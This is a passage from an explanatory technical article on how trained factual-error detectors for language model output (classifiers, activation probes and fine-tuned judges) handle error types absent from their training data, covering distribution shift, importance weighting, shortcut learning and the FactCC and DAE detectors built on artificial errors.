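# How well trained factual-error detectors catch types of error they have not seen

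## What is a supervised factual-error detector, and when is an error type unseen?

A supervised factual-error detector is a classifier that flags false or unsupported statements in text written by a language model. Its developers train it on examples that human annotators or other models have labelled "erroneous" or "correct", then run it on unchecked text. Such tools exist because a language model's errors are common and read as smoothly as the rest of its prose. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports error rates on RAGTruth, a benchmark of close to 18,000 responses that models wrote from source passages. Unsupported content appeared in 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and in more than 50% of responses from some weaker models.

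A factual error, which most papers call a hallucination, is a statement that the source text does not support or, if there is no source, a statement that is false. The generator is the model whose text the detector checks.

A generator can make different types of factual error, such as swapping a name, inventing a figure or merging two events into one. A detector's training set will contain plenty of examples of some types and few or none of others. How well the detector catches the missing types matters in practice, because nobody can list in advance every type of error a generator will make.

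### Three forms of trained detector

One common form of detector is a text classifier that takes the source and the output together. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, describe the usual version for news summaries. A pretrained encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, takes the article and the summary as one sequence. A small final layer then uses one of those vectors to output probabilities for "factual" and "non-factual". Other versions locate the error. Goyal and Durrett also test a model that checks each grammatical link between two words and labels the summary non-factual if any link fails. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, score every token (a word or word fragment). Entailment models, which decide whether one text follows from another, are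 closely related to these classifiers.

A probe is a much smaller classifier, and it works on a language model's internal activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. A linear probe takes one such vector h and computes

P(error) = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight per dimension, b is a constant, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists of finding w and b from labelled examples. The baseline in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) has the same shape without the constant, and takes h from a single token position. Rathmayr and colleagues average over all the tokens of the response, at a middle layer. They also depart from the habit of probing the generator itself: a separate "observer" model processes the finished response, so the probe can check text from a closed model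 whose activations are out of reach.

The third form is a language model fine-tuned to give a verdict. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, to take a document and a claim and return a label with an explanation. The model first learns to imitate a larger model's explanations. Further training then rewards correct labels and explanations that help an untuned model reach the right label. The average score over 12 datasets (macro-F1, out of 100) rose from 56.3 for the untuned model to 86.4. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to answer "True" or "False" to a claim, and uses the probability the model assigns to "True" as the score.

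All of these differ from a prompted judge, which is a language model asked whether a text contains an error. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several kinds of detector on the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses and measured AUROC, the probability that a random erroneous response gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one (0.5 is chance). A probe on a small observer model scored 0.879 and a supervised span classifier 0.864. The same observer model scored 0.661 when prompted for a verdict, and the entailment model MiniCheck scored 0.663. The judge had only one untuned prompt, so its figure is a lower bound. The probe and the span classifier had both trained on RAGTruth, with the same tasks, six generators and annotation rules as the test, so their lead was measured on familiar kinds of data.

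### Support by a source and truth about the world

Si and colleagues count a claim c as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true". A detector for this has to compare the claim with the document, but it needs no knowledge of the subject.

A summary can be true even when its source doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses an article about a London mayoral election that never mentions the year. A summary that adds "2016" is correct about the year, but the article doesn't support it. More than 90% of the unsupported additions in the paper's sample of BBC summaries were wrong, but that proportion may not hold for better-informed models.

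*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines the difference formally. Let R be the source and c a claim in the answer. Under the support criterion, an answer counts as a hallucination if R fails to establish some c. Under the truth criterion, it counts only if R contradicts some c, or if some c is checkable and false. The two criteria would give opposite labels to the date in the "2016" summary. So a detector that learned the support criterion will seem to raise false alarms on a test set labelled for truth, even when it applies the support criterion correctly.

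Some detectors are given no source to check a claim against. Qin and colleagues split long answers into single claims, labelled each claim with the help of Google Search, and then trained detectors that receive the claim without the search results. Any information such a detector uses about an obscure subject must already be in the model's weights. When it misses an error, the error may be of an unfamiliar kind or the model may never have learned the relevant fact, and a test score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

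### One source sentence, three errors

Suppose the source says: "The council approved the bridge in March and rejected the tunnel in May." A generator could go wrong in at least these ways:

- "The council approved the bridge in May." (a swapped date)
- "The council approved the £40 million bridge in March." (an invented detail)
- "The council approved the tunnel in March." (two merged events)

Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the source, and extrinsic if it adds information the source does not contain. The swapped date and the merged events are intrinsic errors. The price is extrinsic, and it could still be correct because nothing in the source contradicts it.

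Every word of the summary that merges events occurs in the source, so a check for new names or numbers would miss the error. To catch it, a detector has to track which verb belongs with which object and which month. Goyal and Durrett classify such mistakes as event-related errors, separate from errors in entities (names, dates, quantities) and in other noun phrases. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) groups the categories of earlier datasets more coarsely, by whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic and whether it is in a noun phrase or a predicate.

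Intrinsic and extrinsic errors can be hard to tell apart. If the summary had moved the bridge to June, the month would be new to the text, which suggests an extrinsic error. But the statement would also contradict the source, which is how *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an intrinsic error. Annotators disagree over such cases. The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed, as *HalluLens* (2025) judges extrinsic errors against the model's training data rather than a source document.

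### When a type is unseen, and what else can change

An error type is unseen for a given detector if that detector's training data contain no labelled examples of it. For example, merged events are an unseen type for a detector trained only on swapped dates and invented details, but not for one trained on merged events.

Whether an error type counts as unseen depends on how finely the types are divided. If the only categories are intrinsic and extrinsic, a detector trained on swapped dates has already seen the category that includes merged events. Training sets also often don't record error types. For example, Rathmayr and colleagues reduce RAGTruth's marked spans to one yes-or-no label per response, so finding out which types the probe was trained on requires going back to the annotations. "Unseen" refers only to labelled examples. The underlying language model's pretraining text probably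 included every kind of mistake people make, but without labels showing which sentences were wrong.

Papers on how well detectors generalise often fail to distinguish between four different changes. One is a new error type, the case just described. For example, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trains a probe on invented author names in citations, then tests it on invented titles, venues, years and identifiers.

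A detector can catch a smaller share of errors on new data just because the mix of known types has changed, even if none of the types is unseen. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented details and 40% of merged events. If four errors in five are invented details and the rest are merged events, it catches 80% of all errors. If the proportions are reversed, it catches 50%. Mixes do vary this much in practice. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors in one model's summaries of BBC articles were extrinsic, while errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were mostly intrinsic.

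Third, the task or domain may change, from council reports to medical notes, or from summaries to dialogue. Fourth, a different generator may write the text. *HalluPeer* (2026) isolates this last change. Its detectors were trained on errors that one model had planted in scientific peer reviews, then tested on errors that two other models had planted using the same list of error types. On the first of three tasks, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

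The distinction affects what one can conclude from Rathmayr and colleagues' results. When they removed a generator from the training data, AUROC on that generator's text fell by at most about 0.02. When they tested the same kind of probe on a new dataset, HaluEval, it scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question answering, depending on the observer, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's summaries. If both results are labelled "generalisation", they can be used to argue that detectors generalise well or that they generalise badly, though neither experiment held out an error type.

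A new dataset usually brings several of these changes at once. Si and colleagues note that errors in summaries tend to distort the source subtly, whereas systems that answer from retrieved passages often ignore the passages. Moving from one task to the other therefore changes the mix of errors and may add new types. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors do no better than random outside their training distribution. This is a serious failure, but because the dataset changed, we can't tell how much of it comes from unfamiliar errors.

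### Two senses of "reference-free"

A detector called "reference-free" can still be supervised. In *HalluCounter* (2025), the term means that the detector needs no reference text or knowledge base when checking, but the detector is a trained classifier that uses how well several answers to the same question agree. Li, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, include a supervised method among their reference-free ones, and it performed best. Qin and colleagues' detectors are reference-free in use but were trained on labels derived from search.

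A reference-free detector may still have been trained on labelled errors, and "label-free" is the better name for one that wasn't. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes one label-free example, contrast-consistent search, as a method by Burns and colleagues that recovers a signal for truth from a model's activations without direct supervision. Only being label-free bears directly on unseen types. A reference-free detector that learned from labelled errors has error types missing from its training, like any other detector trained that way. A label-free detector has no labelled types, so if it does worse on merged events than on swapped dates, the cause must be something other than which types were labelled.

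### Measuring detection

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an error. The following invented counts show how the resulting flags affect the usual measures.

| Statements | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swapped dates | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Invented details | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Merged events | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All errors | 72 | 28 | 100 |
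| Correct statements | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 72%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Plain accuracy would be 88.2%, which is lower than the 90% a detector would score by never flagging anything. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on errors (72%) and on correct statements (90%), which gives 81%. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, scores 50%.

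The detector catches only 20% of merged events, and its balanced accuracy in telling them from correct statements is 55%, barely above chance. Merged events make up only a fifth of the errors, so this failure is hard to see in the overall figure of 81%.

Recall by type can also make a detector look better than it is if the false-alarm rate is missing. In Tang and colleagues' tests on summaries of BBC articles, a simple ChatGPT prompt caught between 74% and 94% of errors, depending on the type. Its balanced accuracy on the same benchmark was only 60% to 69%, so it must also have flagged many correct summaries.

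AUROC measures how well a detector ranks errors above correct statements, without using a threshold. If two errors have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct statements have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector can rank statements well and still have a badly placed threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had a higher AUROC than the span classifier (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792). On the two generators that made errors in only about a tenth of their responses, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 while its AUROC stayed above 0.8. Part of that drop occurs because false alarms lower F1 more when errors are rare.

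Pooling responses from different generators can also inflate AUROC. The same probe scores 0.894 on all six generators pooled, but averages 0.857 when each is scored separately. Some generators err far more often than others, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by rating those generators' responses as more suspect, even if it cannot tell correct from incorrect responses by the same generator.

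## Why might a trained detector miss errors of a new type?

A detector's recall over all errors is the average of its recall on each type, weighted by how common the types are:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of errors that are of type i, and rᵢ is the detector's recall on that type. The formula holds for any detector as long as each error belongs to exactly one type.

An invented example shows how much one new error type can lower recall. Suppose 80% of the errors in a detector's training data are entity swaps (a wrong name, date or number) and 20% are negations ("did not approve" for "approved"). On fresh errors in the same proportions, its recall is 0.95 for entity swaps and 0.90 for negations, so overall recall is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.94. Now suppose the detector is used on text from a generator that often merges events, an error type missing from the training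 data, and its recall on merged events is 0.30.

| Error type | Share in training | Share in use | Recall | Missed per 1,000 errors in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entity swaps | 80% | 30% | 0.95 | 15 |
| Negations | 20% | 10% | 0.90 | 10 |
| Merged events | 0% | 60% | 0.30 | 420 |

Overall recall in use is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.555. The detector still catches the types it was trained on as well as before, and without the merged events its recall in use would be 0.9375. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct statements throughout, its balanced accuracy falls from 0.945 to about 0.75.

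A recall of 0.30 on merged events is poor, but a detector with no information about them would do much worse. Such a detector would flag merged events about as often as it flags correct statements, 5% of the time, and its overall recall would be 0.405. Some of what the trained detector learned from swaps and negations has therefore carried over to merged events. If its developers tested it on held-out examples from the training data, they would measure a recall of 0.94 and would see neither this carry-over nor the drop in recall, because those examples contain no merged events.

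### What filtering leaves behind

People often use detectors as filters, deleting or rewriting whatever the detector flags. The errors that survive are the ones it missed, and type i makes up this share of them:

pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / (1 − R)

For merged events that is 0.42/0.445, or about 94%. They were 60% of the errors before filtering.

The filter still helps. If 1,000 of 10,000 statements are wrong, it removes 555 errors and 450 correct statements, which lowers the error rate from 10% to about 5%. But running the same detector again would remove nothing more, since it has already passed every remaining statement.

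Merged events are also underrepresented among the errors the detector catches, making up 180 of 555, or 32%. A team that sends only flagged statements to annotators and retrains on the results will underestimate how common merged events are. Checking unflagged text is slower but more informative. In this example, 200 randomly chosen unflagged statements would contain about ten errors, nine of them merged events.

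### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers distinguish several kinds of shift between the training data and the data a detector is used on. Let x be the detector's input, such as a source and a claim, and y the label, "error" or "correct". Their joint distribution can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and each kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other unchanged.

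Under covariate shift, the distribution of claims, p(x), changes, but the relationship between a claim and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same.

Under label shift, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls target shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Errors become more or less common but look the same as before. A fixed detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, but the share of its flags that are correct changes. With a recall of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about half of all flags are correct when 5% of statements are wrong, and about 82% when 20% are wrong. Fine-tuned detectors can also learn the error rate of their training set. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on RAGTruth summaries with mostly low hallucination rates, and that predicted similarly low rates on two other datasets where the true rates were distributed differently.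 Those datasets may also have contained different types of error, so label shift may not be the only cause of the mismatch.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same claim gets a different label. Switching the question from "does the source support this?" to "is this true?" changes the label of some claims, such as the correct but unsupported "2016" in the election summary.

A new error type is a covariate shift as long as the labelling rule stays fixed. For example, the claim "The council approved the tunnel in March" was unsupported by the council report even before any generator wrote it. The shift is not a pure label shift, because the errors look different. It is an awkward covariate shift because the new claims come from a region where the training data had no errors.

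### Why reweighting fixes a changed mix but not a missing type

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which counts each training example more or less heavily according to how common such examples are in use. The weight is a ratio of probabilities, w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x). Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, give the identity behind it. For any quantity f,

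average of w(x)f(x) over the training distribution = average of f(x) in use

provided that everything which occurs in use also has some probability in training.

Suppose first that the mix of known types changes from 80% swaps and 20% negations to 30% swaps and 70% negations. Each swap then gets a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and each negation gets 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. Reweighting the old test results gives a recall of 0.80 × 0.375 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 3.5 × 0.90 = 0.915, the same value as the formula for R gives. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that a missed negation raises the loss more than a missed swap does.

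The required weight for merged events is 0.60/0, which is undefined. Software won't report an error, because it only computes weights for the examples it has, none of which are merged events. It will weight swaps by 0.375 and negations by 0.5, and the weighted shares will add up to 0.40 instead of 1. If it then rescales them to add up to 1, as is common, it will estimate recall at 0.9375, while true recall is 0.555.

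With only a handful of labelled examples, the weight is defined but unstable. If merged events were 0.1% of 10,000 training errors, there would be ten of them, each with a weight of 600, and one wrong label could do a lot of harm. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a softer version that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would turn 600 into about 24, but the weighted errors would no longer match the mix in use. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier work requires the ratio to be bounded or known exactly, an assumption that avoids this problem.

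In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the difference between rare and missing groups. They trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and recorded accuracy on the group each model handled worst. When they rebalanced the training of the final classifier, this accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading correlations and by 11.9 points on datasets where one label was rare. On datasets whose test groups were absent from training, it fell by 0.4 points, and rebalancing the training of the underlying features also lowered it by 0.4 points. The datasets with absent groups were all image collections, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text, but the result is to be expected, because a group with no training examples has zero weight however the data are rebalanced.

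Whether an error type counts as missing for reweighting depends on how one describes the data. Chen and colleagues have users write short yes-or-no functions, such as "does this text contain a negation?", and compute weights from the answers rather than the raw text. If the detector's success depends only on properties that old and new errors share, these weights can be used to estimate its performance on an error type nobody has labelled. The method still assumes that every relevant property seen in use also occurred in training. Merged events would violate that assumption if, for example, every training error contained a word from outside the source.

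### A limit on the error, and what it leaves open

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do when the data change. For every classifier h in a family H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

where ε_T(h) is the error rate of h on the target data, the data in use.

- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source data, meaning fresh data like the training set.
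- d measures how different the two sets of inputs are, as far as classifiers in H can tell. Take any two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data. The largest gap that any pair can produce, doubled, is d.
- λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the single classifier in H that makes this sum smallest.

One can estimate d from unlabelled text. Doing so adds a term to the bound for sampling error, and this term shrinks as the samples grow. Computing λ requires labelled target data.

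In the example, suppose half of all statements are errors, so that ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and assume that swaps, negations and correct statements look the same in training and in use. Source error is then 0.055. Merged events make up 30% of the statements in use and none of those in training. If H is flexible enough to contain two classifiers that disagree on every merged event and on nothing else, they disagree on none of the source data and on 30% of the statements in use, so ½d is 0.30. If λ is 0.02, the bound is 0.055 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.375.

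The detector's actual error in use is about 0.25. It would be about 0.34 if the detector caught no merged events, and about 0.04 if it caught all of them. The bound is 0.375 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on how the detector treats merged events. A large d therefore means that a good score on familiar data no longer guarantees a good score in use, though the detector may still do very well.

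A large λ is more worrying because it means that no classifier in the family does well on both sets of data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that we then can't expect to find a good classifier for the target by training on the source data alone. Conflicting labels would make λ large, and so would a family of classifiers too simple to express the right rule. Two linear probes can disagree in fewer ways than two large networks can, which tends to make d smaller, but there may be no single set of weights that separates both old and new errors from correct statements.

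*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no training method can do without these conditions in general. One of its constructions uses closely spaced points on a line. The training data occupy every other point and all have the label 0, while the target data occupy the points in between and all have the label 1. No point has two different labels, so this counts as covariate shift, and a classifier that cuts the line at a threshold can barely separate the two sets. Yet a threshold classifier fitted to the training data gets nearly all the target data wrong. The paper proves that, under covariate shift, no method that lacks labelled target data is guaranteed to succeed when only d is small or when only λ is small.

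These worst-case theorems show that there are problems on which every method fails. The points on a line are one such problem, because the training labels carry no information about the other labels. Swapped dates and merged events, however, are alike in that the source doesn't support the claim. We can't determine from the theorems how much a trained detector uses this similarity.

### Rules that agree in training and differ afterwards

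A detector can score well in training without having learned to judge whether sources support claims. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from it. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) or position. It used position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved to other corners.

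The same thing could happen with factual errors. Suppose every training error either adds a "not" or introduces a name, date or number that isn't in the source. A detector could reach a perfect training score with either rule below. The source is again "The council approved the bridge in March and rejected the tunnel in May."

| Claim | Rule A: flag any new name, number or "not" | Rule B: flag what the source does not support |
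|---|---|---|
| The council approved the bridge in March. | passes | passes |
| The council approved the bridge in July. | flags | flags |
| The council did not approve the bridge. | flags | flags |
| The council approved the tunnel in March. | passes | flags |

The rules disagree only on the last claim, which is of a type the training data don't contain. More training examples of swaps and negations wouldn't help, because the rules agree on all of them.

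Chance can affect which rule a network learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same entailment model, BERT, 100 times on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On familiar test data, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On claims that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and guessing would score 50%. These claims resemble merged events because they reuse the words of the original sentence, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will accept them. BERT is small and old by current standards, so the range may not apply to newer detectors. The weakness of familiar test sets does carry over, since scores on one couldn't distinguish the best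 of the 100 models from the worst.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good scores on held-out familiar data. Even if one of these models follows the right rule, the scores give no reason to choose it over the others. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the right rule does. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its score. A factual-error detector could go wrong in either way. If annotators missed most merged events and labelled them correct, Rule A would fit the training labels better than Rule B, and repeated training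 would keep producing Rule A. If the training data contained no merged events, the rules would fit equally well, and results on merged events could vary from run to run.

Some evidence suggests that real detectors rely on surface features. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* attributes much of the leading method's score on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small network to predict human judgments of summaries from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if this network was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six detectors they tested, including a prompted GPT-4o-mini, did best on easy summaries and worse on hard ones. Two older detectors dropped sharply, while the newer trained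 detectors and the prompted model held up better at medium difficulty. They also found that MiniCheck and another trained detector, UniEval, often gave a summary a lower score when it was reworded to include a "not" without changing its meaning, as a detector partly following Rule A would.

The hard summaries differ from an unseen error type. Mislabelled summaries would also tend to fall in the hard group, because surface features that usually predict the label would point strongly to a different label from the one given. Some of the drop may come from this mislabelling.

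Training on labelled errors can also make a detector worse at catching other types. In *anomaly detection*, where a model learns what normal data look like and flags departures from it, developers sometimes add a few labelled anomalies. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data, training on them improved detection of similar anomalies but was likely to make detection of different, unseen ones much worse. Adding labelled anomalies was more useful when they looked unlike normal data. Factual errors often differ from a correct sentence by a single word, which suggests that the harmful case is the relevant one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study's models were anomaly detectors rather than classifiers of claims. Dropping the labelled errors has its own difficulty, because there is a theoretical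 limit to learning from correct examples alone.

### Why a detector might cope anyway

The definition of a factual error doesn't list types, so a detector that has learned to check whether claims are supported will flag a merged event for the same reason that it flags a swapped date. On this view, "merged event" is a category researchers use to sort errors afterwards, and its absence from the training data matters no more than the absence of claims about tunnels. Yang and colleagues' framework allows for this by separating the core features that determine a label from attributes that vary. If a model relies only on the core features, a new attribute doesn't make it less accurate.

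A modern detector also probably does not learn to check whether a claim is supported from its labelled errors alone. The language model it is built on has already been trained on a vast amount of text, and predicting that text well requires keeping track of who did what. Fine-tuning may only have to connect this ability to a yes-or-no answer, and a few error types might be enough for that. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved accuracy on the group where the model did worst, though this is only indirect evidence about text.

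Theory also offers some support. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) considers problems where the true rule belongs to the family of models being fitted. For a large set of these problems, ordinary training on source data alone does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, even with no limit on the weights w(x). For example, if a relationship is a straight line, points from one end are enough to estimate it at the other.

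The error in that theorem shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples. I_S describes how precisely the training data determine each of the model's parameters, and I_T describes how much the model's predictions in use depend on them. If predictions about merged events depend on a parameter that swaps and negations barely constrain, this quantity becomes very large, and if the training data don't constrain it at all, I_S has no inverse. So even this favourable theorem requires training errors that cover every part of the rule. A detector can learn to spot dates that aren't in the source, for example, without learning to match verbs to their objects.

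The closest experimental analogue comes from image classification. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) trained classifiers on broad categories and tested them on subcategories they had never seen, as if a model had to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after training on poodles and terriers. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Retraining the last layer on the new subcategories recovered only part of the loss, so the features from earlier layers were also less useful for those subcategories. Human volunteers, who saw example pictures without the category names, lost very little accuracy. They had an easier task, with only two categories at a time, and already knew what dogs look like. Still, the result shows that subcategories of the same category share recognisable features, and that the models' difficulty came from what they had learned. Models that were more accurate on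 familiar subcategories also kept a larger fraction of their accuracy on new ones, which gives some reason to expect better detectors to lose less.

The argument from support is strongest for detectors that compare the claim with a source. A probe or a source-free detector may instead pick up signs of the generator's uncertainty, which not every error leaves. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that different hallucinations come from failures at different points in the generator's processing, and that each family of detectors observes only some of these points. It also argues that when a model is confidently and consistently wrong, uncertainty is a weak signal and comparison with outside evidence is the most direct check. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) traces some of these confident errors to misleading associations in the generator's training text, and reports that standard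 detectors miss them and that they persist in larger models. A detector may miss such errors because its input lacks the information it needs, not because it learned a shortcut. Still, detectors that use the generator's internal states don't always fall to chance on new data. The trained baselines in *CHORD* (2026) kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 on a benchmark left out of training, as long as the generator stayed the same.

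Whether a detector will miss a new type of error therefore has to be tested, and the competing explanations predict different results. A detector that checks whether statements are supported should catch merged events about as often as it catches familiar errors of similar difficulty. One that relies on new names and negations should flag merged events about as often as it flags correct statements, or less often, because merged events contain no new words. The recall of 0.30 in the example lies between these two predictions. It could come from a detector that checks support unreliably or from one whose shortcut happens to work on some merged events.

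## Do detectors trained on artificial errors catch the errors that models make?

Labelled errors are expensive to collect. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge news summaries for *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, but the workers agreed too rarely for the labels to be reliable. The researchers labelled a small test set themselves and made a much larger training set by adding errors to correct sentences. Artificial errors are useful for studying unseen types because researchers choose which errors go into the training data, and real models also make other kinds.

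### How FactCC makes its errors

FactCC, the detector from that project, is BERT with a small classifier on top. Its training data start as single sentences copied from CNN and Daily Mail articles. A copied sentence is correct by construction, and the team also counted a sentence as correct after translating it into another language and back. A program then damages these sentences in several ways:

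- An entity swap replaces a person, place or organisation with another from the same article.
- A number swap does the same with dates and quantities.
- A pronoun swap turns "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife".
- A negation turns "snow was predicted" into "snow wasn't predicted", or removes a "not" that was already there.

The program also repeated or deleted random words so that the detector's training examples would include clumsy wording like that of neural summarisers. It produced just over a million examples, about half of which contained factual errors.

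Kryściński and colleagues chose these operations after studying the output of summarisers, where wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common mistakes. But every replacement name or number comes from the article, so the swaps produce intrinsic errors and no invented details. In the council example, the program could change the date of the bridge's approval from March to May but could not add a price of £40 million. It would also be unlikely to swap the bridge for the tunnel, because it searches for named entities, and "bridge" and "tunnel" are common nouns.

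FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 72.7% on 503 summary sentences written by models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same BERT model scored 51.4% after training on MNLI, a large collection of human-written entailment examples, so training on artificial errors clearly helped. But the MNLI model did better on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that heavily reword the article, scoring 59.9% to FactCC's 54.1%. Kryściński and colleagues had expected this, because MNLI contains freely worded claims and their own method of generating training examples never paraphrases several sentences at once.

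They also read through FactCC's mistakes, most of which involved violations of common sense that a person would spot easily. It also failed on claims whose support was scattered across the article, and the recipe for artificial errors did not adequately cover errors about time or about whom a pronoun refers to.

### Low-ranked paraphrases and the dependency-arc detector

In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) instead took their errors from a model's output. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of a sentence and ranked them. Goyal and Durrett assumed that the lowest-ranked versions were the most likely to contain errors, so they labelled a grammatical relation in the bottom three as unsupported if it appeared in neither the original sentence nor a reference paraphrase. If the top-ranked version also contained the relation, they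 left it unlabelled. Their hand labels for 100 sentence pairs agreed with the automatic labels 82% of the time.

These errors resemble what Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call semi-natural data, which contains errors a model made itself, but under conditions chosen to make it fail. Belikova and Rykov warn that fully synthetic data may contain artefacts of how it was constructed, so a good score on it may not carry over to natural errors.

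The detector that Goyal and Durrett trained on these labels is called DAE, for dependency arc entailment. A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object. "The council approved the tunnel in March" contains the links approved–council, approved–tunnel and approved–March, and the source supports all of them except approved–tunnel. An encoder processes the source and the claim together, and for each arc the detector computes

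P(label) = softmax(W[h₁; h₂; e])

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors for the two words, e is a vector for the type of link, and W holds the learned weights. Since every arc has its own label, training shows the detector where in the sentence the error is. Negation is a weak point. "Approved the bridge" and "did not approve the bridge" share the link between verb and object, so the word vectors have to carry the difference.

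Goyal and Durrett then trained DAE on one kind of artificial data and tested it on others. The figures are percentage accuracies on individual arcs.

| Training data | Word swaps | Low-ranked paraphrases | Harmless synonyms | Unsupported additions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word swaps | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 80.0 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| Paraphrases and synonyms | 90.5 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 73.9 |
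| Paraphrases, synonyms and additions | 92.4 | 87.8 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

The detector trained on word swaps had an accuracy of 29.6% on synonyms. The recipe for synonyms produces only supported arcs, so this means a false-alarm rate of about 70%. The recipe for additions labels only unsupported arcs, so accuracy there is recall, and the same detector caught 80% of the additions without having trained on any. It seems to have learned something close to "flag any changed word". The detector trained on paraphrases had slightly lower recall on additions, 75%, but a false-alarm rate on synonyms of only 17%.

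### The 2021 comparison with real summaries

A year later, Goyal and Durrett tested detectors trained on both kinds of artificial error against real errors. They used 50,000 examples made with FactCC's operations and 40,000 made from low-ranked paraphrases, with separate sets for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. All their detectors were built on ELECTRA, an encoder about the size of BERT. One judged the whole summary, and another, DAE, judged individual arcs. A third, DAE-Weak, also judged arcs but was trained with only one label per summary, under the constraint that a wrong summary must contain at least one wrong arc that is absent from the source.

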